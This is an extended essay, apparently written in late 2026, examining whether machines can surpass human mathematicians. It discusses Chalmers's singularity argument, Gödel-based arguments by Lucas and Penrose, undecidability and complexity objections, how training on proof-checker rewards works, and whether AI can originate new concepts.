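Turing replied that imitating a machine doesn't require predicting it. His example was a differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and so gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer could not predict exactly what such a machine would print as the value of π. But it could choose at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and a person questioning both machines would struggle to tell them apart.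 Similarly, a machine doesn't need to reproduce Gauss's exact thoughts to do mathematics as well as he did.

In the best-known objection, J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that human minds can do things that no computer can. Chalmers points out that, whether or not their logic works, the premise is about physical systems in general, and computers are only one kind. Penrose himself believes that the brain is a mechanical system that uses unusual quantum processes. If he is right, engineers could in principle build a device that uses the same processes. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that people don't think by following explicit rules for manipulating symbols, but he allowed that the brain might work by some lower-level mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Language models are networks of this sort, so his objection doesn't apply to them.

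John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system could copy all of a brain's behaviour without understanding anything. Chalmers sets this objection aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour. That definition is good enough for asking who produces the most important results, but the objection still matters to anyone who thinks the purpose of mathematics is understanding.

A larger gap in the argument is that it gives no instructions for building such a machine. Turing compared programming a brain to writing a treatise about family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to write. Chalmers's version relies on emulation, or simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour, and nobody is close to doing that with a human brain.

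Turing had already suggested an easier way in 1950, which was to build a simple "child machine" that could learn and then educate it, partly with rewards and punishments. He had tried this with one machine and taught it a few things. He expected that the teacher would often have little idea what was going on inside the pupil. This is a fair description of how companies now develop language models. Emulation shows that something other than a brain should be able to do what a brain does, but developers got results by training machines that nobody had modelled closely on a brain.

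### The brain is not the best possible researcher

People have had brains of about the modern size for well over 100,000 years, but the oldest surviving proofs are less than 3,000 years old. Evolution therefore cannot have shaped the brain for research. It favoured people who survived and raised children, and the ability to do number theory is a side effect. The brain also has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its nerve cells rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second. Chalmers doubts that human thinking is anywhere near the limits set by physics.

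Machines don't share these constraints. In 1950 Turing noted that electronic components already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells. Good expected them to become about a million times faster, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, though he thought a machine far better than any person at every intellectual task would also need to do many things in parallel. Memory has grown even more. Turing knew of estimates that the brain stores between 10¹⁰ and 10¹⁵ binary digits, and he leaned towards the lower ones. 10¹⁰ digits is about 1.25 gigabytes, much less than a cheap phone now holds, and 10¹⁵ is 125 terabytes, which fits on a handful of large hard disks.

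The number of copies probably matters most. Educating one mathematician takes about 25 years, whereas developers can train a model once and then run as many copies as they can afford. This is how OpenAI's agents did about a century of continuous work on the Navier–Stokes equations in 88 hours.

Faster thinking is not the same as better thinking, so Chalmers treats the two separately. A dog that thought a thousand times faster would still not prove theorems, and ten thousand copies of a mediocre mathematician might make no progress on a problem that one very good mathematician could solve. But quantity can sometimes make up for quality in research, because somebody only has to find a proof once.

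Chalmers himself identified a subtler problem in a talk he gave the year before his paper appeared. Going beyond human intelligence, he said, needs an "extendible method", and neither having children nor emulating a brain is one (The New Atlantis, 2009). Parents produce human-level intelligence all the time, but this has not taught them how to produce anything more intelligent. A perfect copy of a brain would likewise be only as clever as the original. Machines could therefore match people without being able to surpass them.

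Developers seem able to keep extending training. They can use a larger network, more text, more practice or more computing, and for several years the models have kept improving when they do. In July 2025 the best models were solving problems written for schoolchildren, and by November 2026 one of them was doing much of the work on the Riemann hypothesis. This trend could still stop, but there would have to be some reason for it to stop at exactly the human level. The most plausible reason is that models learn from human writing.

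Klainerman thinks people have advantages that no measure of intelligence captures. They live in bodies and know hunger, pain, fear and desire, and they have taste, faith and competitiveness. He says these shape which questions people pursue and what they think is worth creating. If he is right, that is a reason to expect people to do some parts of research well, especially choosing what to work on. But a machine with none of these traits might still do research better, because it might have advantages that people lack.

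### Development will continue unless something stops it

Chalmers adds the phrase "absent defeaters" to each of his premises. Defeaters include disasters such as nuclear war, a lack of interest in building better machines, and deliberate prevention. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard an early version of the argument, complains on his blog, Rationally Speaking (2009), that when somebody in the audience asked what a defeater was, Chalmers named more or less anything that people or nature could put in the way. Pigliucci argues that Chalmers was therefore only claiming that something will happen unless something prevents it.

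In his paper, Chalmers tightened the definition of a defeater to something that stops people or machines from using an ability they have to build intelligent systems. If they lack the ability, that counts against his premises instead. This answers most of the complaint, though Chalmers admits that the line is blurry. If progress ended because better models became too expensive, for example, he says one could classify the obstacle either way. The classification hardly matters to whether anything in principle keeps humans ahead, because a shortage of money is a practical bottleneck, but it matters much more for predicting what will happen by 2030.

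Human brains show that intelligence is possible, but that alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will build something better. Klainerman makes a good comparison with living cells. Biologists have spent about seventy years trying to make one from simple chemicals. They can make several of the parts but cannot get them to sustain one another. The chemist James Tour claims that even with every molecule and genetic sequence they wanted, researchers would still not know how to assemble a cell.

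Klainerman uses the comparison to argue against the idea of AI that improves itself with no human involvement. The premise here is less ambitious, because people can go on directing the work. The history also differs, since the biologists he describes keep finding that their problem is harder than they thought, whereas mathematicians in 2026 kept finding that AI had reached things they had expected to wait many years for.

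It is now a realistic possibility that people will deliberately stop AI from taking over research. Klainerman reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development of the most advanced models, and that politicians were discussing aggressive oversight. borretti.me's *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, a blog post that otherwise treats AI's takeover of mathematics as certain, ends by arguing that people can choose not to make themselves obsolete. If governments banned AI development, humans might keep the lead while the ban lasted, but the reason would be the ban and not any limit on what machines can do.

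### How a machine can train on its own proofs

The general argument applies to every kind of research, but some people think AI will surpass humans sooner in mathematics because computers can check the work. *Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025) describes a talk in which the theoretical computer scientist Sanjeev Arora pointed out that a proof assistant can mark a model's answers during training. Progress is slow and expensive when people have to do the marking. A model that needs no laboratory, patients or human judges can practise as much as its owners can pay for.

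Suppose that the statement to prove is that the square of every odd number is odd. One cycle of training goes roughly like this:

1. **Propose.** The model writes 64 attempts in Lean. They differ because the model chooses each word partly at random. One attempt claims that (2a + 1)² = 4a² + 1, which is a mistake. Another correctly expands the square to 4a² + 4a + 1 and rewrites it as 2(2a² + 2a) + 1, which is one more than an even number.
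2. **Check.** Lean rejects the attempt with the mistake and accepts the correct one. Suppose that 16 of the 64 attempts pass.
3. **Reward.** Software gives each accepted proof a reward of 1 and each rejected one a reward of 0. It then adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the choices in the accepted proofs become slightly more likely.
4. **Repeat.** The model moves on to another statement, and later returns to this one with better odds.

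In a standard version of the third step, the software changes each number θ inside the model in proportion to (r − b) × ∂(log p)/∂θ. Here r is the reward for an attempt, b is the average reward for all 64 attempts, and p is the probability that the model would write that attempt. The derivative measures how a small change in θ would affect that probability. In the example b is 0.25, so r − b is 0.75 for each successful attempt, which pushes the model towards repeating it, and −0.25 for each failed one, which pushes the model away from it.

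If all 64 attempts fail, r and b are both zero and the model learns nothing. It also learns nothing if all of them succeed, so it improves only on statements that it proves in some attempts but not others. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is one in a thousand, a thousand attempts produce at least one success about 63% of the time. When p is one in a billion, the same number of attempts produces one about one time in a million. Developers therefore need many statements of gradually increasing difficulty, so that success on each level makes the next one reachable, and Arora expects machines to write these statements too.

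Turing pointed out in 1950 that rewards alone are a very slow way to teach, because the pupil can receive no more information than the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child who had to learn the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess. The child would be hit many times before learning it. He proposed teaching the machine through language as well. Language models learn from text before they learn from rewards, which gives them a reasonable chance of proving at least the easier statements.

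According to *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, the best argument against rapid progress is that this kind of training "doesn't generalize well". It has worked very well in coding and formal mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but might do much less for work that depends on intuition. Klainerman objects to the description of mathematics as a closed system, which he attributes to the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman. He argues that mathematics looks closed only if its purpose is to settle known problems in established fields, whereas mathematicians also create new concepts and fields, often in response to physics. I don't think this weakens the case for proof-finding, where the loop has a clear signal to learn from. But the loop alone gives no reason to expect the same progress in theory-building, because Lean can't check whether a definition is good.

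### Whether a model can exceed the people it learned from

A common objection is that a system trained on human writing can at best write as well as humans do. Klainerman argues more carefully that books and papers record ideas after somebody has put them into words, but leave out the thinking that produced them. Training on them is like being given a score without the music the composer may have heard before writing it down.

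The main reply is that the training loop teaches the model things that were never in the text, because the model learns from whether Lean accepts its proofs. If an unusual trick works, the model becomes more likely to use it, whether or not any mathematician has tried it. Klainerman acknowledges in an endnote that some systems train on feedback from their own attempts, and he compares this to AlphaZero, the Google DeepMind program that became far better than any human at chess and Go by playing against itself.

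People also learn through practice what books leave out. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), a profile of Tsimerman, describes how his supervisor at Princeton, Peter Sarnak, gave him very hard problems. Tsimerman would work on one for months and report that he had got nowhere, and Sarnak would say "Great" and give him another. Sarnak wanted him to learn where the difficulties were. He says this is much better learned when you "try something, fail, form an intuition, and try again", a process that resembles reinforcement learning.

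Checking a model's attempts lets it do better than the writers it imitates, even without extra training. Suppose a model, like the mathematician it imitates, has a 1% chance of proving a certain statement in one attempt. If it makes 500 independent attempts and Lean checks each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts are not fully independent, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes, but the effect is still large. A model has also been trained on far more text than any one person has read, so it can combine published methods that nobody had put together, as Claude did in August.

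These replies all depend on having a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Klainerman asks what a machine would have been optimising if it had discovered algebra, calculus or general relativity, and nobody has a good answer. But this is a problem of measuring success, and it would be just as serious for a model that had never seen human writing.

### Predictions and the record of "never"

The last argument is historical. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, begins its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* with the observation that computers surpass human abilities in new ways every year. If this continues, they will eventually surpass humans at research too.

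People who predicted limits on what machines could do have a poor record. In 1950 Turing listed things that people said no machine would ever do, including learning from experience, using words properly and doing something really new. He noticed that people seldom gave reasons for these claims, and suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were clumsy and specialised and had tiny memories. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly blamed scientists' doubts about thinking machines on "primitive scientific induction". In his radio talk Turing declined to offer the usual reassurance that some human characteristic would always be beyond a machine, because he believed that "no such bounds can be set".

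Tsimerman is the most prominent mathematician to have drawn the same conclusion about his own field. He told Quanta Magazine in July 2026 that he expected AI to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. He ended his Fields Medal lecture by suggesting that within a few years it would be superhuman at proposing conjectures and insightful definitions as well as at proofs (Freiberger and Thomas 2026, *ICM 2026*). He has stopped taking graduate students because he worries about preparing them for a career that may not exist. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* confirms that he was leaving for OpenAI, not Google DeepMind as Freiberger and Thomas write.

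Klainerman calls Tsimerman's prediction irresponsible, partly because it demoralises young mathematicians. That is a reason to be careful about saying it, but it doesn't affect whether the prediction is true. His better reason is that solving famous problems doesn't demonstrate an ability to invent concepts. Since Tsimerman made the prediction, AI has done much of what he expected with proofs, but there is far less evidence about definitions.

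The history of automation also supports the more comfortable conclusion that people will keep finding new research to do. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg wrote in 2014 that computers keep taking over work that used to count as research, and that mathematicians have always moved on to something else. Understanding AI found that many mathematicians still think this way. Machines have taken over one task after another and people have so far always found new ones, which fits both conclusions. I find Ellenberg's less convincing now than in 2014, because a language model can learn the next task by practising it. Earlier programs could do only what a person had worked out how to program, so there was always a gap between one automated task and the next.

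The failed claims that AI would "never" do something are strong evidence about the next task that a program can check, but much weaker evidence about judging which problems matter. Under Laplace's formula, if something has happened in all of n similar cases and we know nothing else, the chance that it will happen next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten fallen barriers would give 11/12, or about 92%, for the next one. The formula fits poorly here because the cases are not similar. AI tends to reach the easier tasks first, so the remaining ones are harder on average. Nearly all the famous barriers that have fallen, including chess, olympiad problems and open conjectures, also had a definite test of success. Turing himself thought that human affairs were poor material for this sort of generalisation.

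People may also be choosing examples after the fact. Until November, a sceptic could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky's canary, is better evidence because people had picked it in advance.

Forecasts with dates have a mixed record. Most of the general forecasts below come from a list in Chalmers's paper, and Mowshowitz reports the ones about the Riemann hypothesis.

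| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: by about 2000, a computer will fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in a five-minute typed conversation | Too early. Language models managed it in the 2020s |
| Good, 1965: a machine far better than any person at all intellectual activities, probably by 2000 | Too early |
| Vernor Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Still open |
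| Yudkowsky, 1996: a "singularity" of runaway machine intelligence by 2021 | Too early |
| Ray Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2030 | Still open |
| Chalmers, 2010: human-level AI before 2040 would be surprising, but is more likely than not by 2100 | Still open |
| Metaculus, July 2026: a solution to the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s | Too late |
| Metaculus, a week before the proof: 2035 | Too late |

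The people who thought hardest about superhuman machines in the twentieth century expected them too soon, while forecasters in 2026 expected the Riemann proof much too late. Claude did no better. When asked for the chance of success within a 40-day window, it answered 0.05% and said that anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. This record gives no particular reason to trust Tsimerman's forecast of two years or to assume it will take longer.

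Forecasters can also overreact to one surprise. Mowshowitz reports that after the Riemann proof, one prediction market's odds that somebody would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the problem of whether every question whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the jump was too large. A proof about prime numbers is some evidence that AI is better at mathematics than traders had assumed, but very little evidence about how hard P versus NP is.

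## Does logic or computation set a limit that binds only machines?

The argument that machines could do any research people can do assumes that machines can do what brains do. Several philosophers and scientists believe that a theorem refutes this assumption, at least for computers. The best-known arguments for this view start from Kurt Gödel's 1931 work on formal systems, and a more recent one starts from the study of which problems take too long to compute. Both sides agree that such theorems limit machines, but they disagree about whether the same limits apply to people.

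### What Gödel proved

A formal system is a list of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them, so exact that a program can check every derivation. The standard example for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms cover counting, addition, multiplication and mathematical induction. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because the ordinary rules of logic allow any statement to be derived from a contradiction.

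Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that every consistent system of this kind that can handle basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved. He did this by using statements about numbers to represent statements about proofs. Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so each can be given a code number, much as a computer stores text as digits. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation with code numbers, and "this formula has a proof" becomes the claim that a number with a certain arithmetical property exists. For any such system F, Gödel could write a sentence G that is true exactly when F has no proof of G.

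Suppose that F did prove G. The proof would have a code number, and F could confirm by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. F would then have proved both G and its negation, that G has a proof, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore has no proof of G. Since that is what G means, G is true.

The theorem is less damaging than people often suppose. In *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, the logician Enayat (2026) notes that it ended the hope that one system could settle every question in mathematics and also certify itself, but it didn't make mathematics unreliable or formal methods futile.

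### Lucas's argument that minds are not machines

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the theorem to argue that no machine could be a complete model of a mind. His argument runs as follows:

1. Take any machine that proves theorems of arithmetic. It has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation, so one can write it out as a formal system F.
2. Construct the Gödel sentence G for F.
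3. If F is consistent, the machine can never produce G as a theorem.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. The person can therefore do something that the machine cannot, so the person is not that machine. The same reasoning applies to every other machine.

One could build a second machine that has G as an extra axiom, but it would have a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas pointed out that even a machine that kept adding Gödel sentences for ever would still have one, because it would need a finite rule for generating them, and one can construct a Gödel sentence for the system that includes the rule.

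Alan Turing had already replied to this kind of argument in 1950. He said a person could score a "petty triumph" over one machine at a time, but never over all of them at once. Lucas answered that he was asking only whether minds and machines were the same, not which was superior. He accepted that machines might do better than people in nearly all respects, and called the question they couldn't answer "niggling".

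This concession removes most of the argument's importance for research. A machine that outdid every mathematician at everything except recognising its own Gödel sentence would have surpassed humans in mathematics by any sensible measure, and Lucas could still say that it was not a mind. He even allowed that engineers might one day build something so complicated that it could answer the Gödel question, but he would then have said that they had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense.

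### Seeing that a system is consistent

The argument also fails at its fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true if F is consistent. Chalmers (1995) points out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that F can prove this conditional too. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove that it is consistent. The person therefore has an advantage over the machine only if the person knows that F is consistent and the machine does not.

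People have good reason to believe that Peano arithmetic is consistent, since its axioms are plainly true of the whole numbers, but a machine can use that reason too. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, the philosopher Koellner (2018) describes how a stronger system, second-order arithmetic, proves that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and how third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic. Mathematicians move up this hierarchy by accepting stronger axioms, and a program can work with those axioms as well.

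For an unfamiliar system, consistency can be extremely hard to see. Koellner's example is Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis added as an axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that every whole number passes a certain calculation. If it were false, some number would fail, Peano arithmetic could confirm the failure, and the enlarged system would contain a contradiction. If it is true, all the axioms are true and no contradiction can follow. The system is therefore consistent exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Nobody knew whether it was when Koellner wrote, and mathematicians know now only because Alpöge and Claude found a proof.

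Lucas's argument requires people to have this ability for every consistent machine, including one that reproduces all their own mathematical reasoning. He argued that a person may reasonably assert their own consistency for informal reasons that nobody could turn into a complete formal proof. This may be right, but machines can also give informal reasons. A language model's output is not limited to what it can derive in Lean, and it can write an informal argument that Lean's rules are consistent as easily as a logician can.

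Lucas also reports a suggestion by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that people are inconsistent machines, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to them. Lucas objected that an inconsistent machine would assert anything, while people withdraw a contradiction when they notice one. His objection works only for a machine that draws every logical consequence of its contradictions. Language models contradict themselves fairly often without going on to assert that 0 = 1. Chalmers, however, preferred not to rest the case against the Gödel argument on human error. If error were the argument's only flaw, no system that proves only truths could match people's ability in arithmetic, and he found that implausible.

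### Penrose's two versions

Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He drew a more careful conclusion than Lucas, that mathematicians are not using a procedure they could know to be sound. A procedure is sound if it proves only true statements. Chalmers and Koellner both accept this conclusion, but people could still be using a sound procedure that they cannot recognise as sound.

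Penrose thought this possibility far-fetched. If a formal system captured people's reasoning, he argued, they could inspect its axioms and rules one at a time, and they would hardly rely on rules they found dubious. Chalmers replied that the system might be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually answers yes or no. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules, but the rules may be as complicated as the program. The developers of today's language models, for example, have a complete description of each model as a huge list of numbers, but nobody can tell by reading it whether every theorem the model would accept is true.

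Penrose's second version does not require inspecting anything. A mathematician, Maria, supposes that a system F captures all the methods of proof open to her. She trusts her methods, so on this supposition F proves only truths. Let F′ be F with the supposition added as an axiom. If the supposition is true, F′ also proves only truths, so its Gödel sentence is true and F′ cannot prove it. But Maria has just deduced that sentence from the supposition, using only her own methods. Since F′ consists of those methods plus the supposition, it should be able to prove the sentence too. This is a contradiction, so Maria concludes that her methods are not F. Since F could have been any system, her methods are not those of any machine.

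Chalmers considered this a much better argument, and his reply, which he developed from discussions with Daryl McCullough, puts the blame on Maria's trust in herself. Write B(A) for "Maria is mathematically certain of A", and assume that she can follow simple logic and notice what she is certain of. Gödel's method provides a sentence H that is equivalent to "not B(H)". The reply then takes three steps:

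1. If B(H) were true, Maria would notice it, so she would be certain of B(H). She would also be certain of "not B(H)", because H implies it. Her certainties would be inconsistent.
2. Maria can follow step 1 herself. She is therefore certain that if her certainties are consistent, then B(H) is false, and so H is true.
3. If she is also certain that her certainties are consistent, she concludes H. This makes B(H) true, and by step 1 she is inconsistent.

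These steps don't depend on whether Maria is a computer. Anyone who is certain of their own consistency and reasons in this way reaches a contradiction, so the limit on self-knowledge applies to people as well as machines. The contradiction arises even without the assumption Penrose blamed for it, that Maria's methods are those of a machine.

Penrose (1996) replied that one can avoid the paradox by restricting the argument to statements of the form "this particular computation never stops", which excludes H. He described an imaginary reasoner that is always right about such statements and can trust itself without contradiction. This blocks Chalmers's derivation, but the rest of Penrose's argument still has to work under the restriction, and logicians who have tried to state it exactly have not managed to make it work. In *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, Shapiro finds that it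 seems to need an unrestricted notion of truth, one that covers statements about truth itself, and that this makes its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting the notion either invalidate the reasoning or add presuppositions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* shows that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formal version of the argument. One can construct a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only by relying on a pathological feature of that theory.

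Koellner (2018), *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that the argument is invalid even in a natural system that can express statements about truth itself. In that system, nobody can prove or refute the claim that the mind exceeds every machine, so a cleverer proof from the same assumptions would also fail.

### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was more cautious than the people who used his theorem. In a 1951 lecture, he claimed only that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve, or both. His examples of such problems concern Diophantine equations, which are polynomial equations to be solved in whole numbers.

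Suppose some machine F can prove exactly the statements that people can prove, and all of them are true. Then F is consistent, and by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency. People cannot prove it either, and they cannot disprove it, because it is true. The consistency of F is therefore a true statement about numbers that people can never settle. People can avoid such statements only if no machine matches them exactly.

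Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is beyond it. He did not think he had proved this, and he expected a proof only after logicians had resolved certain paradoxes about concepts, such as truth, that apply to themselves. The logician William Reinhardt later showed that the assumptions behind Lucas's argument are compatible with the mind being a machine, although the mind could not then know which machine it is. Timothy Carlson showed that it could still know that it was some machine. In the same way, a person can know that one of a million lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. Koellner thinks that confusing these two kinds of knowledge may have misled people into believing they had proved that the mind is not a machine.

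This debate concerns an idealised mind that never tires, never makes a mistake and has unlimited time. Koellner's version knows every truth of pure logic, including some that contain more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Real people, however, will only ever write a finite collection of texts about mathematics, and for any finite collection there is a program that prints it. Gödel's theorem therefore cannot show that computers are unable to match what human mathematicians actually produce, whichever half of his claim is true.

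### Problems that no procedure can settle

In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert wanted a procedure that would always finish and correctly report whether any given statement in a basic logical language was provable. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no such procedure exists.

The easiest proof of this result uses programs that never stop. Suppose a program called Oracle could always tell whether another program would eventually stop on a given input. One could then write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of any program and uses Oracle to check whether that program would stop if given its own text. If Oracle's answer is yes, Contrary runs for ever, and if it is no, Contrary stops. Now suppose Contrary is given its own text. If it stops, Oracle's answer must have been no, and if it runs for ever, Oracle's answer must have been yes. Oracle is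 wrong either way, so no such program can exist. A statement in Hilbert's logical language can describe what a program does at each step, so a procedure that settled every statement would also settle which programs stop, and therefore cannot exist either.

Klainerman explains that, within a fixed formal system, a computer can check every possible proof in turn and will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If there is no proof, the search may never end. AI can make the search much faster by suggesting promising routes, but no procedure is guaranteed to settle every problem.

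The same limit applies to people. Turing designed his idealised machine to model what a person does when calculating by fixed rules with pencil and paper, so a mathematician who follows a definite method can do no better than the machine. To escape the limit, people would have to answer all such questions correctly without any method, and nothing in their record suggests that they can. For example, a program could test whole numbers one by one and stop if it found a violation of the Riemann hypothesis. For 167 years nobody could say whether such a program would ever stop.

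Also, the theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for every one of infinitely many questions. Any particular question may well have a proof that a person or a machine can find, and good research does not require solving all of mathematics.

A limit can keep AI from surpassing humans only if it applies to machines and not to people. The speed of light limits both bicycles and trains, for example, but trains are still faster. An argument from the theorems of Gödel, Church or Turing therefore has to include the claim that people can do something no computer can. Penrose made this claim. In his own account of *The Emperor's New Mind*, he described unusual quantum processes in the brain, on the poorly understood border between quantum and classical physics, and suggested that no computer could properly simulate them. This claim about physics would need physical evidence, and even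 if it is right, the limit would apply only to computers, not to every machine.

### Whether human-like thinking is too hard to learn

Some problems can be solved in principle but not in practice, because every known method would take longer than the age of the universe. Van Rooij, Guest, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that building an AI with human-like thinking by learning from data is such a problem. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data about how people behave in different situations and can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

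Ingenia's task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed length, that responds to situations as a person might. For a situation s, let B be the set of all possible behaviours and Bₛ the set of those that would be suitably human-like. The program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where n measures the size of the situation. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If 3 of 100 possible responses are human-like, a guesser gets 3% right, and A only has to beat 3% by a margin ε(n) that does not shrink too quickly as situations become more complex. Ingenia doesn't even have to succeed every time. Even so, van Rooij and her colleagues conclude that the task is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for a huge class of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

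Their proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The input is a set of examples, each a string of bits labelled 0 or 1. By assumption, either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin, and the problem is to decide which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable. If Ingenia had an efficient way of learning from any data, one could run it on these examples. Success at predicting the labels would point to the first case and failure to the second, so Ingenia's method would efficiently solve an intractable problem.

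Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this reasoning, which works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer could efficiently generate. But Ingenia was supposed to learn from human behaviour, a particular, highly structured kind of data. Human chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail completely on the strange examples in Perfect-vs-Chance.

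Guerzhoy points out that the proof's mathematics would stay the same if "human behaviour" were replaced with "labelling the pictures in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images. If the proof were valid, it would follow that computers cannot learn to label those pictures, although they have done so since 2012. One could even "prove" that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones. Computer scientists have known for decades that some data is impossible to learn from, including the output of functions designed to scramble information, but nobody has shown that human behaviour is like this.

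A problem that is hard in the worst case isn't necessarily hard in typical cases or in any particular case. For example, one NP-hard problem is to decide whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a list of variables satisfies a given set of conditions. The problem becomes easy when each condition involves only two variables.

One might repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm in their heads, including ones whose output looks random. Guerzhoy doubts this because human working memory is small. People who use pen and paper leave intermediate steps that a model can learn from. He claims only that it remains an open question whether human-like thinking is learnable.

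Even a repaired proof would have little bearing on research, because it would concern how hard it is to imitate people, and a system can be better than people at mathematics without resembling them. Van Rooij and her colleagues are mainly interested in AI as a way of understanding the mind, and they call the AI systems that engineers can build in the near future "at best decoys". A system could deserve that description as a model of human thinking and still prove more theorems than everyone else.

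The newest argument of this type has the same weakness. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that general AI is mathematically impossible because human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They say machines will not cope with environments that are open-ended and non-ergodic (past averages don't reliably predict the future). They also reject high benchmark scores as evidence, partly because test questions have leaked into training data. Leaked answers cannot explain a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, since there was no earlier proof to leak. The argument about unpredictable environments also hardly applies to mathematics, because the rules for a correct proof don't change. It is more relevant to sciences that study living things, economies or the climate, but human scientists use models to study those too, so a system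 that no model can capture would be beyond them as well.

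## Can machines originate ideas, or only solve problems they are set?

No theorem shows that only people can do research, but many mathematicians think that machines have not yet done its most creative part. Nearly every AI result of 2026 answered a question that a person had already asked, in terms that people had already defined. Sceptics conclude that AI has become very good at completing mathematical work that people began, but has not shown that it can begin such work itself.

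### Abel's proof and Galois's theory

Klainerman illustrates the difference with an old problem in algebra. Schoolchildren learn a formula that solves any quadratic equation, one whose highest power is x². In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians found longer formulas, also built from arithmetic and roots, for equations whose highest power is x³ or x⁴. Mathematicians then spent more than 250 years looking for a formula of this kind for x⁵, until Niels Henrik Abel proved in 1824 that none exists.

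In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) points out that Abel's proof also left open why roots solve some fifth-degree equations but not others. One solution of x⁵ = 2 is the fifth root of 2, but no combination of arithmetic and roots solves x⁵ − x − 1 = 0. Collecting more examples of each kind would never explain the difference.

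Around 1830, Évariste Galois explained why some equations can be solved using arithmetic and roots (square roots, cube roots and so on) while others cannot. He studied how an equation's solutions can be rearranged without disturbing the relations between them. For example, x⁴ − 5x² + 6 = 0 has the solutions √2, −√2, √3 and −√3. Swapping √2 with −√2 is allowed because both have the square 2, but swapping √2 with √3 is not, because their squares differ. Four of the 24 possible rearrangements preserve the relations, and together they form the equation's group. Galois showed that an equation can be solved this way exactly when its group can be built in stages from cyclic groups, in which repeating a single rearrangement produces all the others.

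Klainerman writes that Abel's original proof is essentially forgotten, while Galois's ideas became basic to mathematics and science. He also cites Descartes, whose coordinates at first gave new proofs of old geometry theorems but prepared the way for calculus. He adds that physicists and engineers use the concepts and equations of mathematics but rarely care about the exact theorems. If he is right, counting solved conjectures measures a by-product of mathematics rather than its ideas.

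The AI results of 2026 look more like Abel's work than Galois's. Klainerman says that famous problems in established fields suit AI especially well, because people have already formulated the questions and developed the methods. He considers the September result on Navier–Stokes technically impressive but thinks we learn little about real fluids from it. The question he calls foundational is whether flows stay smooth for all time from all but a small exceptional set of starting conditions. November's proof that a flow can blow up without an outside force does not answer this question either, because that flow's starting conditions might belong to the exceptional set.

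Some people at the AI companies agree about the systems they have built. OpenAI's model Astra had just settled several open problems when Noam Brown of OpenAI said that it "isn't building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures", as quoted in an August essay in Alberto's newsletter, The Algorithmic Bridge.

### What a machine would have to aim at

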